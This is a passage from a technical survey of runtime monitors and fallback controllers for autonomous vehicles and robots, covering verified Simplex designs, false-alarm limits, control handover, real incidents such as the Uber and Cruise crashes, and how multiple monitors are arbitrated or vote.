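Two computers can disagree about whether a path is safe simply because they perceive the road differently. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević propose a remedy for self-driving cars in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. The monitored controller, which they call the commander, works out where the road is free and plans a path. The monitor makes its own, simpler map of the free space. A checker passes the path on only if it lies entirely within the free space on the monitor's map. Otherwise, a backup system takes over.

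The monitor's map is less precise than the commander's, so the monitor leaves more room around each obstacle. Suppose a car 1.9 m wide must drive through a 3 m gap between two parked vans. If the commander allows an error of 0.1 m on each side, that leaves 2.8 m, and it may plan a path up to 0.45 m off centre. If the monitor allows 0.4 m on each side, that leaves 2.2 m, and it accepts paths at most 0.15 m off centre. The monitor would therefore reject a path 0.3 m off centre, even though the car would clear the nearer van by 0.25 m.

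In Mehmed and colleagues' design, the monitor sends its map to the commander before the commander plans a path. The commander uses only the space that is free on both maps, so its path passes the checker. Combining the maps can only remove free space, so a faulty monitor cannot lead a working commander to drive into an obstacle that the commander has detected. The car may have to make less comfortable manoeuvres, such as changing lanes to avoid space that only the monitor marks as blocked.

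The proof that this removes false positives uses a model of an ideal car that never fails and a model of a real car whose parts can fail. It works by k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next. The proof shows that a working commander's path always gets through unless the monitor is faulty. An expert built the model and proof in less than a month, and a laptop can check the proof in seconds.

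The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The commander and monitor exchange their data on time.
- If the checker fails, it outputs nothing.
- When the commander and monitor are both working, there is always a path that fits both maps.

The broader safety argument also assumes that only one of the three parts fails at a time.

The assumption that a path always exists is doubtful in tight spaces. If the monitor in the example required 0.6 m of clearance on each side, only 1.8 m of the gap would remain, which is too narrow for the car. Both computers would meet their own specifications, but the monitor would still stop a sound controller.

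A faulty monitor can also cause a wrongful takeover by blocking every path. The proof explicitly allows this, so its guarantee covers disagreements between working computers but not every wrongful takeover as defined here. An obstacle missing from both maps also remains a danger. Mehmed and colleagues leave such missed hazards out of scope and expect designers to prevent them by other means, such as making the two computers sufficiently different.

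### Sharing information in both directions

In Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues let a car's neural network and its verified safety layer help each other. The safety layer is the lidar-based monitor from Perception Simplex. It has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

The new design gives the safety layer the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. If the network misses an obstacle in the car's own lane, the safety layer still brakes. It only releases the throttle for a missed obstacle in an adjacent lane, and it ignores obstacles further to the side.

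When the safety layer rejects an action, it also sends the violated constraints back to the planner, which proposes another action. The car carries out the new action if it passes the check. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the final action is always safe, provided the check never approves an unsafe action and a safe alternative always exists. The proof treats the car's state as fixed while the planner works, so in practice the new proposal has to arrive before the car needs to brake.

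Using the lane estimate is harder to justify because it makes the safety layer depend on unverified output. Bansal and colleagues allow this only if the lane detector and the obstacle detector are independent, meaning neither uses the other's results, directly or indirectly. Then, if only the obstacle detector fails, the safety layer still has the correct lanes, so it brakes when it should.

If both detectors fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe plan when both detectors are faulty is then:

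| Design | Probability of an unsafe plan | With f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 (invented values) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.93 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.30 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | about 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. They compare this to assuming that the brakes work. But with the values in the table, the probability doubles. The effect on total risk depends on how often both detectors fail together, and they use the same sensors, so glare or heavy rain could affect both.

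The lane detector and the obstacle detector may share part of the network. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer must not use the output of any stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because a fault in that stage could disable both layers. If the lane detector relies on such a stage, it could carry the same fault into the safety layer. The researchers state that the two detectors' outputs are independent in the network they tested, but both come from a single end-to-end driving model, so this claim deserves close checking.

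They tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
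| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

None of the cars hit the obstacle near the lane, so every stop for it was unnecessary. The lane information prevented most of these stops without causing a collision in the other test. However, seven successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

The tests took place in clear daylight without traffic, the obstacles never moved, and the lane estimates were assumed to be correct. The tests therefore did not cover the case in which the new design adds risk. They also did not include a cyclist swerving in from the next lane, to which the safety layer would at first have responded only by releasing the throttle.

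The network in CARLA could not accept constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the link back to the planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%) despite an undetected obstacle in its lane. To do so, the planner had to start a lane change before the car reached the point where the safety layer would brake. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both links in one car.

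### Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms

Some monitors have to detect a change in behaviour that is partly random, so a single bad step is only weak evidence of a change. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, the October 2026 paper mentioned in the previous section, gives the example of a robot climbing towards a target. At each step, the robot either moves 0.01 units closer or slips back by the same distance. If it slips a quarter of the time, its distance to the target shrinks by an average of 0.005 units per step, which proves that it will eventually arrive. That distance is the certificate, and the proof requires it to keep falling at that average rate.

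On a steeper slope the robot slips more often, and the proof no longer holds. The monitor detects this by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a capital of 1 and, before each step, stakes part of it on a slip. With a stake of 0.4, a slip multiplies the capital by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the average multiplier is

0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1,

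so the monitor gains nothing on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality says that in such a game, the probability of the capital ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. If the monitor raises the alarm at 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the robot runs.

If the robot starts slipping half the time, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 40 steps. If it slips 30% of the time, the capital takes about 600 steps to reach 20 with the same stake. At that 30% rate, the robot still moves 0.004 units closer to the target per step on average, so a takeover would interrupt a robot that was making progress.

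The limit on false alarms doesn't restrict how many hazards the monitor misses, so the paper also tests detection in simulations of a heated building, a set of water tanks and a standard feedback controller. One version of the monitor weights all past observations equally when choosing its stakes, while another gives more weight to those from similar states. Both have a false-alarm limit of 5%.

| Simulated change | Alarms in 50 runs, equal weights | Alarms in 50 runs, similar states weighted more | Median delay of the second version |
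|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 3,043 observations |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 732 observations |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 observations |
| Feedback controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 16 | – |
| Feedback controller, 20% weaker | 50 | 50 | 2,264 observations |

Weighting similar states more heavily helps when the certificate fails only in some states, as in the building. But the controller that was 5% weaker violated its certificate at every step, and both versions of the monitor still missed the violations in more than half of the runs.

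The paper also gives a number of observations that is enough for the monitor to detect a lasting violation with probability 1 − γ, if it uses a suitable stake:

N ≥ (8/ε²) · ln(1/(δργ)).

Here ε is a lower bound on the average score per observation (for the robot, the amount by which the slip rate exceeds a quarter), δ is the limit on false alarms, and ρ is the capital behind the bet when the violation starts. Halving ε quadruples the number of observations. Tightening the false-alarm limit from 5% to 0.1% increases that number by only 74%, if ρ is 1 and γ is 10%. A strict limit on false alarms therefore adds relatively few observations, while detecting weak faults takes many.

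These delays make the method better suited to gradual changes, such as wear in an actuator, than to a pedestrian stepping into the road. The limit also applies separately to each monitor from the time it starts, so 1,000 vehicles with a limit of 5% each could produce up to 50 false alarms on average. The paper leaves the response to future work, so a designer still has to decide whether an alarm should trigger a takeover or only an inspection.

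### Suppressing the alarm

Another way to reduce wrongful takeovers is to make the system wait for confirmation before it responds to an alarm. The confirmation may come from a second device or from the alarm lasting for some time. Either way, the system can fail to respond to a real hazard while it lacks confirmation.

On the A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005, the independent low-fuel warning took effect only if both fuel computers had failed. According to Littlewood and Rushby, both computers still met the minimum requirements for flight despite their known faults. They did not count as failed, so the warning never reached the pilots.

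The rule made the warning depend on the computers it was meant to back up. Suppose the low-fuel device detects 99% of dangerous fuel problems, but the aircraft detects the failure of its fuel computers in only 60% of these cases. The pilots would get a warning in at most 60% of cases, however good the device was. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem to a mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy, which affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer. The investigators recommended that the low-fuel device should always be able to trigger the warning.

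In the second case, the system waited. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

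The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held back its response for one second. Uber had added this pause, called "action suppression", because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over. After the pause, the car was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

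A rough calculation shows how the pause affected the collision. When the pause began, the car was travelling at about 19 m/s (43 mph) and was about 23 m from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed 26 m to stop, so braking alone probably could not have prevented the collision. But immediate braking would have reduced the speed at impact to about 6 m/s, and the car actually struck her at about 17 m/s.

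The pause was one of several causes. The late prediction had already used up most of the available time, and the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Uber's design relied on her to act during the pause. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and allowed the car to brake hard even when this could only make the impact less severe.

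## How should control pass to the fallback and back?

Uber's pause delayed the response to an alarm. Designers also have to plan what happens after the fallback takes over, including how its first command follows on from the controller's last one and when the controller may take back control.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) records a complete takeover on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. A motor turns the arm to keep the pole balanced upright. A small neural network normally controls the motor, and the fallback is a standard linear controller. The monitor combines the angles of the arm and pole and their speeds into an instability index. The index is zero when the pole is balanced, and the fallback should be able to recover from any state where the index is below 1.

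In one run, a strong push disturbed the pole, and the network's commands drove it further towards falling. The monitor, which runs every two milliseconds, found the index above 1 and selected the fallback. The control program, which runs every four milliseconds, then sent the fallback's commands to the motor. The fallback brought the pole back towards upright, and the monitor reactivated the network once the index was below 0.1, rather than as soon as it fell below 1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from balance, the state was by then at most about a third as far from balance as the takeover boundary is.

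### The first command after the switch

Even if both controllers work well, their commands can differ sharply at the moment of the switch. Suppose a car is in a long bend and its controller is holding the wheels at 4°. The fallback calculates its steering angle, in degrees, as

angle = 2e + I,

where e is how far the car is to the outside of the lane's centre, in metres, and I is a correction that builds up for as long as the car is off centre. This correction gradually supplies the steering that the bend needs. If the fallback has only just started, however, I is zero. With the car 0.5 m off centre, the first command is 1°, and the car suddenly straightens in the middle of the bend.

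Running the fallback in the background is not enough, because its corrections never reach the wheels. The car therefore stays off centre, and the fallback's integral term, I, keeps growing. Engineers call this windup, and it can make the fallback's first command far too large when it takes over.

The remedy is to set I at the switch so that the formula gives the angle already in use. Here I = 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 3, so the first command is 4° and the fallback adjusts it gradually from there. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer.

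A controller with a more complicated internal state may need time to catch up. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) runs only one of its two controllers at a time to save energy and computing power. Before a switch, it runs the idle controller in the background until that controller has caught up with the car's current state. This warm-up does little harm when control is returning to the monitored controller, but it uses up part of the safety margin when the fallback is about to take over.

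A smooth start can also be the wrong choice if the controller's last command was the dangerous one. Ignoring reaction delay, the braking robot from earlier, moving at 10 m/s, stops in 10 m if the fallback immediately brakes at 5 m/s². If the fallback instead starts from the controller's command to accelerate at 2 m/s² and moves steadily to full braking over 0.7 seconds, the robot needs about 14.9 m. The monitor would then have to take over almost 5 m earlier, which would cause more wrongful takeovers. Matching the commands is therefore best suited to the return, when there is time to spare, and to takeovers that don't need an abrupt manoeuvre.

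Control can also pass gradually from one controller to the other. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes the ordinary switch as a pair of weights, 1 for the controller in command and 0 for the other, and replaces it with a weighted mixture of the two. Like the blending described earlier, this is hard to prove safe.

### Stopping rapid back-and-forth switching

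If the monitor returns control at the threshold where it took over, the controller may immediately cross it again. Suppose a robot drifts towards a wall at 0.2 m per second under its controller and moves away at the same speed under its fallback. The monitor checks the distance once a second and takes over below 1.0 m. The table compares a monitor that returns control at 1.0 m with one that waits until 1.5 m.

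| Second | Distance, return at 1.0 m | In command | Distance, return at 1.5 m | In command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 m | Controller | 1.3 m | Controller |
| 1 | 1.1 m | Controller | 1.1 m | Controller |
| 2 | 0.9 m | Fallback | 0.9 m | Fallback |
| 3 | 1.1 m | Controller | 1.1 m | Fallback |
| 4 | 0.9 m | Fallback | 1.3 m | Fallback |
| 5 | 1.1 m | Controller | 1.5 m | Controller |
| 6 | 0.9 m | Fallback | 1.3 m | Controller |
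| 7 | 1.1 m | Controller | 1.1 m | Controller |
| 8 | 0.9 m | Fallback | 0.9 m | Fallback |

Control switches seven times in eight seconds with one threshold, but only three times with two. The difference grows if the monitor checks more often. At ten checks a second, the single-threshold monitor could switch at every check, but the two-threshold monitor would still switch only about every two and a half seconds, because the robot has to cover the half metre between the thresholds. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. The gap has to be wider than the random error in the distance measurements, or noise alone could move a reading across both thresholds.

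Requiring a minimum time in the fallback has a similar effect. In this example, a single threshold with a three-second minimum would produce the same sequence as the two thresholds. But a timer doesn't measure whether the robot has recovered. If something slows the robot's retreat from the wall, the three seconds may pass while it is still close to the threshold.

The minimum time should apply only to the fallback. If the monitor also had to leave the controller in command for three seconds after each return, it could not respond to a new hazard during that time. Luo and colleagues follow the same principle by penalising frequent switching only when their system is deciding whether to return control, not whether to take over.

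Neither remedy addresses why the robot keeps approaching the wall. The controller in the table still steers the robot toward the same place each time it regains control, so the cycle slows but doesn't end.

### Permanent or reversible takeover

One way to end the cycle is never to return control automatically. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original Simplex design disabled a controller after one unrecoverable command and kept it disabled until a person re-enabled it.

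If a monitor wrongly takes over halfway through an eight-hour patrol, a permanent switch keeps the controller off for the remaining four hours, while a reversible one might keep it off for only ten seconds. The ispace lander showed how much harm a permanent decision can do, since its software wrongly rejected the altimeter and never accepted its readings again.

A reversible takeover gives a faulty controller more chances to cause an accident than a permanent one does. Suppose a lasting fault makes the controller create a new hazard every ten seconds, and the monitor misses 1% of hazards, each independently. If the controller gets control back after every takeover, it creates 360 hazards in an hour, and the probability that the monitor misses at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 97%. If the first takeover is permanent, the probability is 1%. A designer could compromise by locking the controller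 out after the third takeover, which keeps the probability at about 3%.

Whether control returns automatically can also depend on how serious the event is. Nesti and colleagues tested a rover that drives along corridors, with three safety zones around it. If an obstacle enters one of the two outer zones, the fallback limits the rover's speed to 1.5 or 1 m/s until the obstacle is no longer in the zone. If an obstacle enters the innermost zone, the rover stops, and the neural network regains control only after a human operator acknowledges the stop.

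### Neural Simplex

In Phan and colleagues' design, the monitor can return control to the controller automatically after a takeover. While the fallback is in command, the system retrains the controller, a neural network, to keep it from repeating its mistake.

Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the network. The first simulates the network controlling the machine and allows the return if the network would not trigger another takeover within a set number of steps. The second requires the machine to be far enough from the takeover threshold. An earlier framework returned control only if the machine would stay safe for the next two steps whatever the controller did. They consider this more conservative than their simulation, which accounts for what the controller would do.

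They used the distance condition for a simulated rover that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s, and it can brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 m to stop. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 m and 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors' lines of sight gives a takeover distance of 0.41 m at top speed. The return distance adds five control steps at top speed:

0.41 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.81 m.

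Even if the rover then drives straight at an obstacle, the monitor cannot need to take over again in the next four steps.

The fallback has to be able to move the rover to this return distance. If it only braked, the rover could stop 0.3 m from an obstacle and stay there for ever. Phan and colleagues' fallback therefore stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe direction and drives it until the return condition holds.

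While the fallback drives the rover, the network keeps proposing commands, which are not carried out. A simulation calculates where each command would have taken the rover, and the training algorithm assigns a reward, which is a large negative number if the command would have triggered a takeover. The algorithm does not use the fallback's commands as examples, because the network might learn to imitate the fallback's cautious driving.

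Phan and colleagues tested the value of this penalty on a simulated pendulum. In one version, the system replaced every unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the network on the replacement. In the other, it penalised the network for the unrecoverable command. They then ran the trained networks from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every run, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps, while the penalised networks never issued one. A monitor that corrects a controller during training without penalising it can therefore leave the controller dependent on those corrections.

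The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the monitor took over in 456 runs. To measure the effect of retraining, Phan and colleagues ran the network without the fallback from another 1,000 positions. Before retraining, the network would have triggered a takeover in 100 of these runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it would have triggered a takeover in 8 and reached the target in 970. Three million more steps of the original training helped less than the roughly 71,000 retraining updates, probably because retraining concentrated on situations that had led to takeovers.

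The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar sites. Retraining during operation also changes the network that engineers tested, so the monitor may catch a different share of hazards, as it did in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment.

### Dynamic Simplex

Luo and colleagues leave the controller unchanged and focus on when to give control back to it. They point out that a takeover has to be quick, but the return can wait while the fallback keeps the machine safe. Their system therefore takes over based on a fast estimate and plans the return more carefully.

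The fast estimate comes from a neural network trained on simulated drives. It predicts each controller's average speed and probability of a collision in the current conditions, and the system selects the controller with the better combined score. For the return, the system simulates many possible futures over the next three stretches of road, with changing weather and traffic and possible camera faults. It gives each future a score of

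speed − collision risk − 0.5 × switching penalty,

with all three quantities on comparable scales, and chooses the option with the best expected total. With 500 simulations, this takes almost a second. The system also does not return control at intersections, at roundabouts or during lane changes, although tests without these rules gave similar results on three of the four routes.

Luo and colleagues ran the system 30 times on each route in the CARLA driving simulator. They compared it with a one-way design, which never returns control, and a simple two-way design, which uses the fast estimate to switch in both directions. The table shows the number of runs, out of 120, in which the car failed to finish its route.

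| Front camera | One-way | Simple two-way | Dynamic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Blocked from time to time | 30 | 21 | 3 |
| Blocked permanently | 31 | 33 | 6 |

In runs without camera faults, Dynamic Simplex returned control 0.7 to 3 times on average, depending on the route, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 times for the simple two-way design. On the motorway route, its median time was 362 seconds, compared with 427 for the simple two-way design and 565 for the one-way design.

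Nearly all the one-way failures came from a suburban route that the fallback, driving alone, did not finish once in 30 attempts. On this route, the one-way design's median safety score was 0.58 out of 1, while both two-way designs scored 1, although Luo and colleagues call the one-way design the safest of the three. Returning control was safer there because the fallback drove worse than the controller it replaced.

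The system has no formal guarantee. Its estimates come from simulated drives on the same roads as the tests. Luo and colleagues expect a real vehicle to add a verified rule for takeovers.

Later work has tried to make the return of control both simple and provable. Jäger and colleagues, whose delivery robot appeared earlier, return control when the robot enters a small inner region where they have proved that the fallback is stable, rather than after a minimum time. They also tried shrinking this region by up to 20% on their measure to prevent rapid switching. In simulation, this made no systematic difference, because the region was already well inside the takeover boundary.

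Returning control can still take a long time if the fallback has trouble reaching the inner region. With the real robot and a prediction of 0.75 seconds, the faster fallback took an average of 2 seconds to return control on the widest circular track and 12.7 seconds on the tightest. The fallback with the wider recoverable region averaged between 2 and 3 seconds on every track. Each average comes from only four to eleven takeovers, but the results suggest that designers should also judge a fallback by how soon it returns control.

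Bansal and colleagues note that Neural Simplex passes information from the safe side to the network only at the level of basic control. Their Synergistic Simplex, described in the previous section, extends the exchange to perception.

### When the fallback is the dangerous choice

Like the monitored controller, a fallback has operating limits. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that it may be safe in only part of the machine's operating range.

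Time can be one of these limits. Phan and colleagues also tested Neural Simplex on a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the device cannot remove insulin from the body, so the fallback turns off the pump. But if the pump stays off too long, the patient's blood sugar rises dangerously. The takeover condition in the simulation considered only low blood sugar, so a permanent takeover would meet it and still harm the patient.

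A fallback can also act on wrong information. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order, it moved about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before stopping again.

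Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another accident. According to Cruise's recall report of November 2023, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it selected this manoeuvre instead of keeping the car where it was. The company changed the software so that the car would stay still in such a case. The car should have stayed where it first stopped, but the second stage of the fallback moved it. A fallback with several stages therefore needs a check before each one, especially before the vehicle starts moving again.

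Two years later, in the same city, cars caused a problem by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask the company to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. But in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Waymo acknowledged that it had received more requests for confirmation than it could handle.

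Some cars stopped before an intersection with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle, and Fortune (2025) reports that drivers had to swerve around them. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Fortune put the number of Waymo cars in the city in the hundreds, so the larger figure may count some cars more than once. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and suspended the service. The city's supervisors examined the failure at a hearing in March 2026.

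Stopping to ask for help can be a good fallback for one car, but it relies on staff who serve the whole fleet. Suppose they can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. The stopped cars may also block others, which then need help.

In response, Waymo updated its software to give its cars more information about regional power cuts, which could reduce the number of requests. A test with one car at one dark intersection would probably not have revealed the problem, because staff could have answered the car's request at once.

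## How do several monitors share authority, and how is the arrangement assessed?

A vehicle with several monitors needs a rule for which one prevails. Suppose a winged drone is flying towards a hill near the edge of its permitted airspace, and two monitors trigger in the same control cycle. The geofence monitor commands a steep turn, while the terrain monitor commands a climb with the wings level. Each command is the right response to one of the hazards, but the drone can't fully carry out both. If its wings can produce lift of 2.5 times its weight, a climb with level wings leaves a net upward force of 1.5 times its weight. In a 60° bank, only half of the lift points up, so the net upward force is 0.25 times its weight, a sixth as much, and the drone might hit the hill if it tried to climb while turning.

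Under ASTM F3269, the safety monitor chooses the fallback and must give the switch a single selection, even when its internal checks recommend different ones. The designer has to define clear priorities, which the standard doesn't prescribe. Its 2017 edition does list the state of the aircraft, the relative outcomes and the time each recovery takes as factors to weigh. Nagarajan and colleagues include arbitration among the problems that need more research.

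Recovery time can decide which maneuver comes first. Suppose the climb takes 2 seconds and the turn takes 4. If the drone is 3 seconds from the hill and 8 seconds from the boundary, it can avoid both hazards by climbing first and then turning, which takes 6 seconds in total. If it is 10 seconds from the hill and 5 seconds from the boundary, it has to turn first. A rule that always dealt with terrain first, because a crash is worse than a boundary violation, would complete the turn a second too late. Such conflicts are rarer when monitors trigger only at the last safe moment, since the terrain monitor would not yet have triggered 10 seconds from the hill.

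### One hazard per monitor

NASA built a set of priorities into its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a software framework for autonomous aircraft. Lead researcher Mark Skoog, who had worked on the F-16's Auto GCAS, argues in an interview for Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single program checking for every hazard would be as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system. EVAA therefore has separate monitors. In *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, Skoog limits each module to one safety function, so engineers should be able to verify the ground-collision check without also verifying the geofence.

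When several monitors trigger, each calculates how bad the outcome would be if it did not get control. A function called the Moral Compass compares the results and gives control to the monitor that predicts the worst outcome. The calculation follows "rules of behavior" that a regulator can set and that can differ between, say, a desert and a city. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the rules put human safety above property and property above the mission. In some circumstances they allow an unpiloted aircraft to destroy itself to avoid a piloted one.

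This ranking settles a conflict that Skoog described to Aviation Week, in which one monitor steers away from another aircraft and towards rocks, while a second steers away from the rocks and towards the aircraft. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog classes a collision in the air as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property, so an unpiloted drone would risk hitting the rocks. With passengers on board, hitting the rocks would also cause loss of life, and the rules would need a finer ranking of harms.

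Flight tests of EVAA began in May 2017. In one, the aircraft flew near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, and control passed among the route-following program, the geofence monitor and the ground-collision monitor. Skoog lists this as a successful resolution of conflicting monitors, but gives no count of flights, conflicts or wrong choices. The test therefore shows that the arbitration can work in flight, but not how often it fails. NASA has since delivered a version of the software to several other agencies, according to Warwick in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software*.

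Giving priority to the monitor that reports the worst consequence can go wrong if some monitors are less reliable than others. Suppose an air-collision monitor with a poor camera reports a danger to life, which the rules score at 100, but only 2% of its alarms are real. At the same moment, a geofence monitor reports a violation with a score of 10, and 90% of its alarms are real. The air-collision monitor gets priority if the rules consider only consequences. If they multiply each score by the chance that the alarm is real, the air-collision monitor scores 2 and the geofence monitor scores 9, so the geofence monitor gets priority. Without this weighting, the least reliable monitor could cause most of the wrongful takeovers if it watched for the worst hazard.

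Another NASA team gave priority to the monitor it had verified most thoroughly. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, describes a drone with a geofence unit called Safeguard, whose warnings take priority because it has the highest assurance level on board. An early warning makes the drone hold its position while the operator decides what to do, and an urgent one makes it land. This rule could let a well-verified monitor for a minor hazard override a less well-verified monitor for a serious one.

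Sometimes one manoeuvre satisfies every monitor, so the monitors don't need to be ranked. NASA shows a simulated flight through mountains in which the aircraft could clear the terrain only by turning left. If a geofence lay to the right, a left turn would satisfy both monitors. To find such a manoeuvre, the arbitration function needs to know which escapes each monitor rules out, and the monitors' commands alone don't include that information. Skoog's diagram of EVAA's second version shows monitors reporting manoeuvres that are not viable, which appears to meet this need.

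### When monitors vote

Designers can also have several monitors check for the same hazard and vote on whether it is present. Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of safe flights and misses 5% of real hazards, and the monitors' errors are independent.

If either of two monitors can trigger a takeover, a safe flight continues undisturbed only when both stay silent. The probability of a false trip is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and the probability of a miss is 0.05² = 0.0025. If both have to agree, a false trip has a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001, but a miss has a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. With three monitors and a majority vote, the probabilities are

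3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003 for a false trip, and

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073 for a miss.

A majority vote among three monitors causes fewer wrongful takeovers and misses fewer hazards than a single monitor. Over 100,000 flights, 100 of which involve a real hazard, one monitor would cause about 1,000 wrongful takeovers and miss five hazards. The three voting together would cause about 30 wrongful takeovers and miss fewer than one hazard on average.

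A shared sensor undermines this result. Suppose each monitor is individually as reliable as before, but a tenth of its errors come from a sensor that all the monitors use, so they all make those errors at once.

| Rule | False trip, independent errors | Miss, independent errors | False trip, shared sensor | Miss, shared sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
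| Any of two | 0.0199 | 0.0025 | 0.0189 | 0.0070 |
| Both of two | 0.0001 | 0.0975 | 0.0011 | 0.0930 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0073 | 0.0012 | 0.0109 |

The majority vote now causes about four times as many false trips, and the shared sensor causes about 80% of them. Adding more monitors cannot bring the false-trip rate below 0.001 while they all use that sensor. The Space Shuttle's engine monitor also required two thermometers to agree, but all of its thermometers contained the same type of brittle wire.

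Voting among monitors for different hazards doesn't help. If a vehicle has ten monitors for ten hazards and any one of them can take control, about 9.6% of safe flights will end in a wrongful takeover, even if each monitor wrongly takes over on only 1% of them. Giving each monitor a single hazard makes the system easier to verify, but every added monitor adds false alarms. A majority vote for each hazard would reduce the 9.6% to about 0.3%, but it would require thirty monitors, three for each hazard.

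### Linking monitors at different levels

Many vehicles have several levels of control. A mission planner chooses destinations, a navigation program steers towards them, and a third program turns the wheels. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, give such levels their own monitors and fallbacks. These Simplex units can work in parallel or in series, with the output of one feeding the next, and one can be nested inside the monitored controller of another. A single switch for the whole vehicle would have to account for every combination of controllers, or 1,024 for ten units with two controllers each.

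Each component has an assume–guarantee contract, which states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For example, the planner may guarantee safety provided the navigation program behaves in a certain way. If the navigation program guarantees that behaviour, the two together guarantee safety. Engineers can prove each component's guarantee separately.

Their example is a small rover that has to visit a series of targets without running out of power. It has no map, and it can recharge only at power stations that it happens to pass. The planner's fallback sends it back to the last station, and the navigation program's fallback retraces the recorded path. The navigation contract guarantees that the way back will use at most (1 + ε) times the energy of the way out, where ε is an allowance for errors. The planner relies on this promise and turns the rover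 back when its battery level B satisfies

B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + (1 + ε)E₄.

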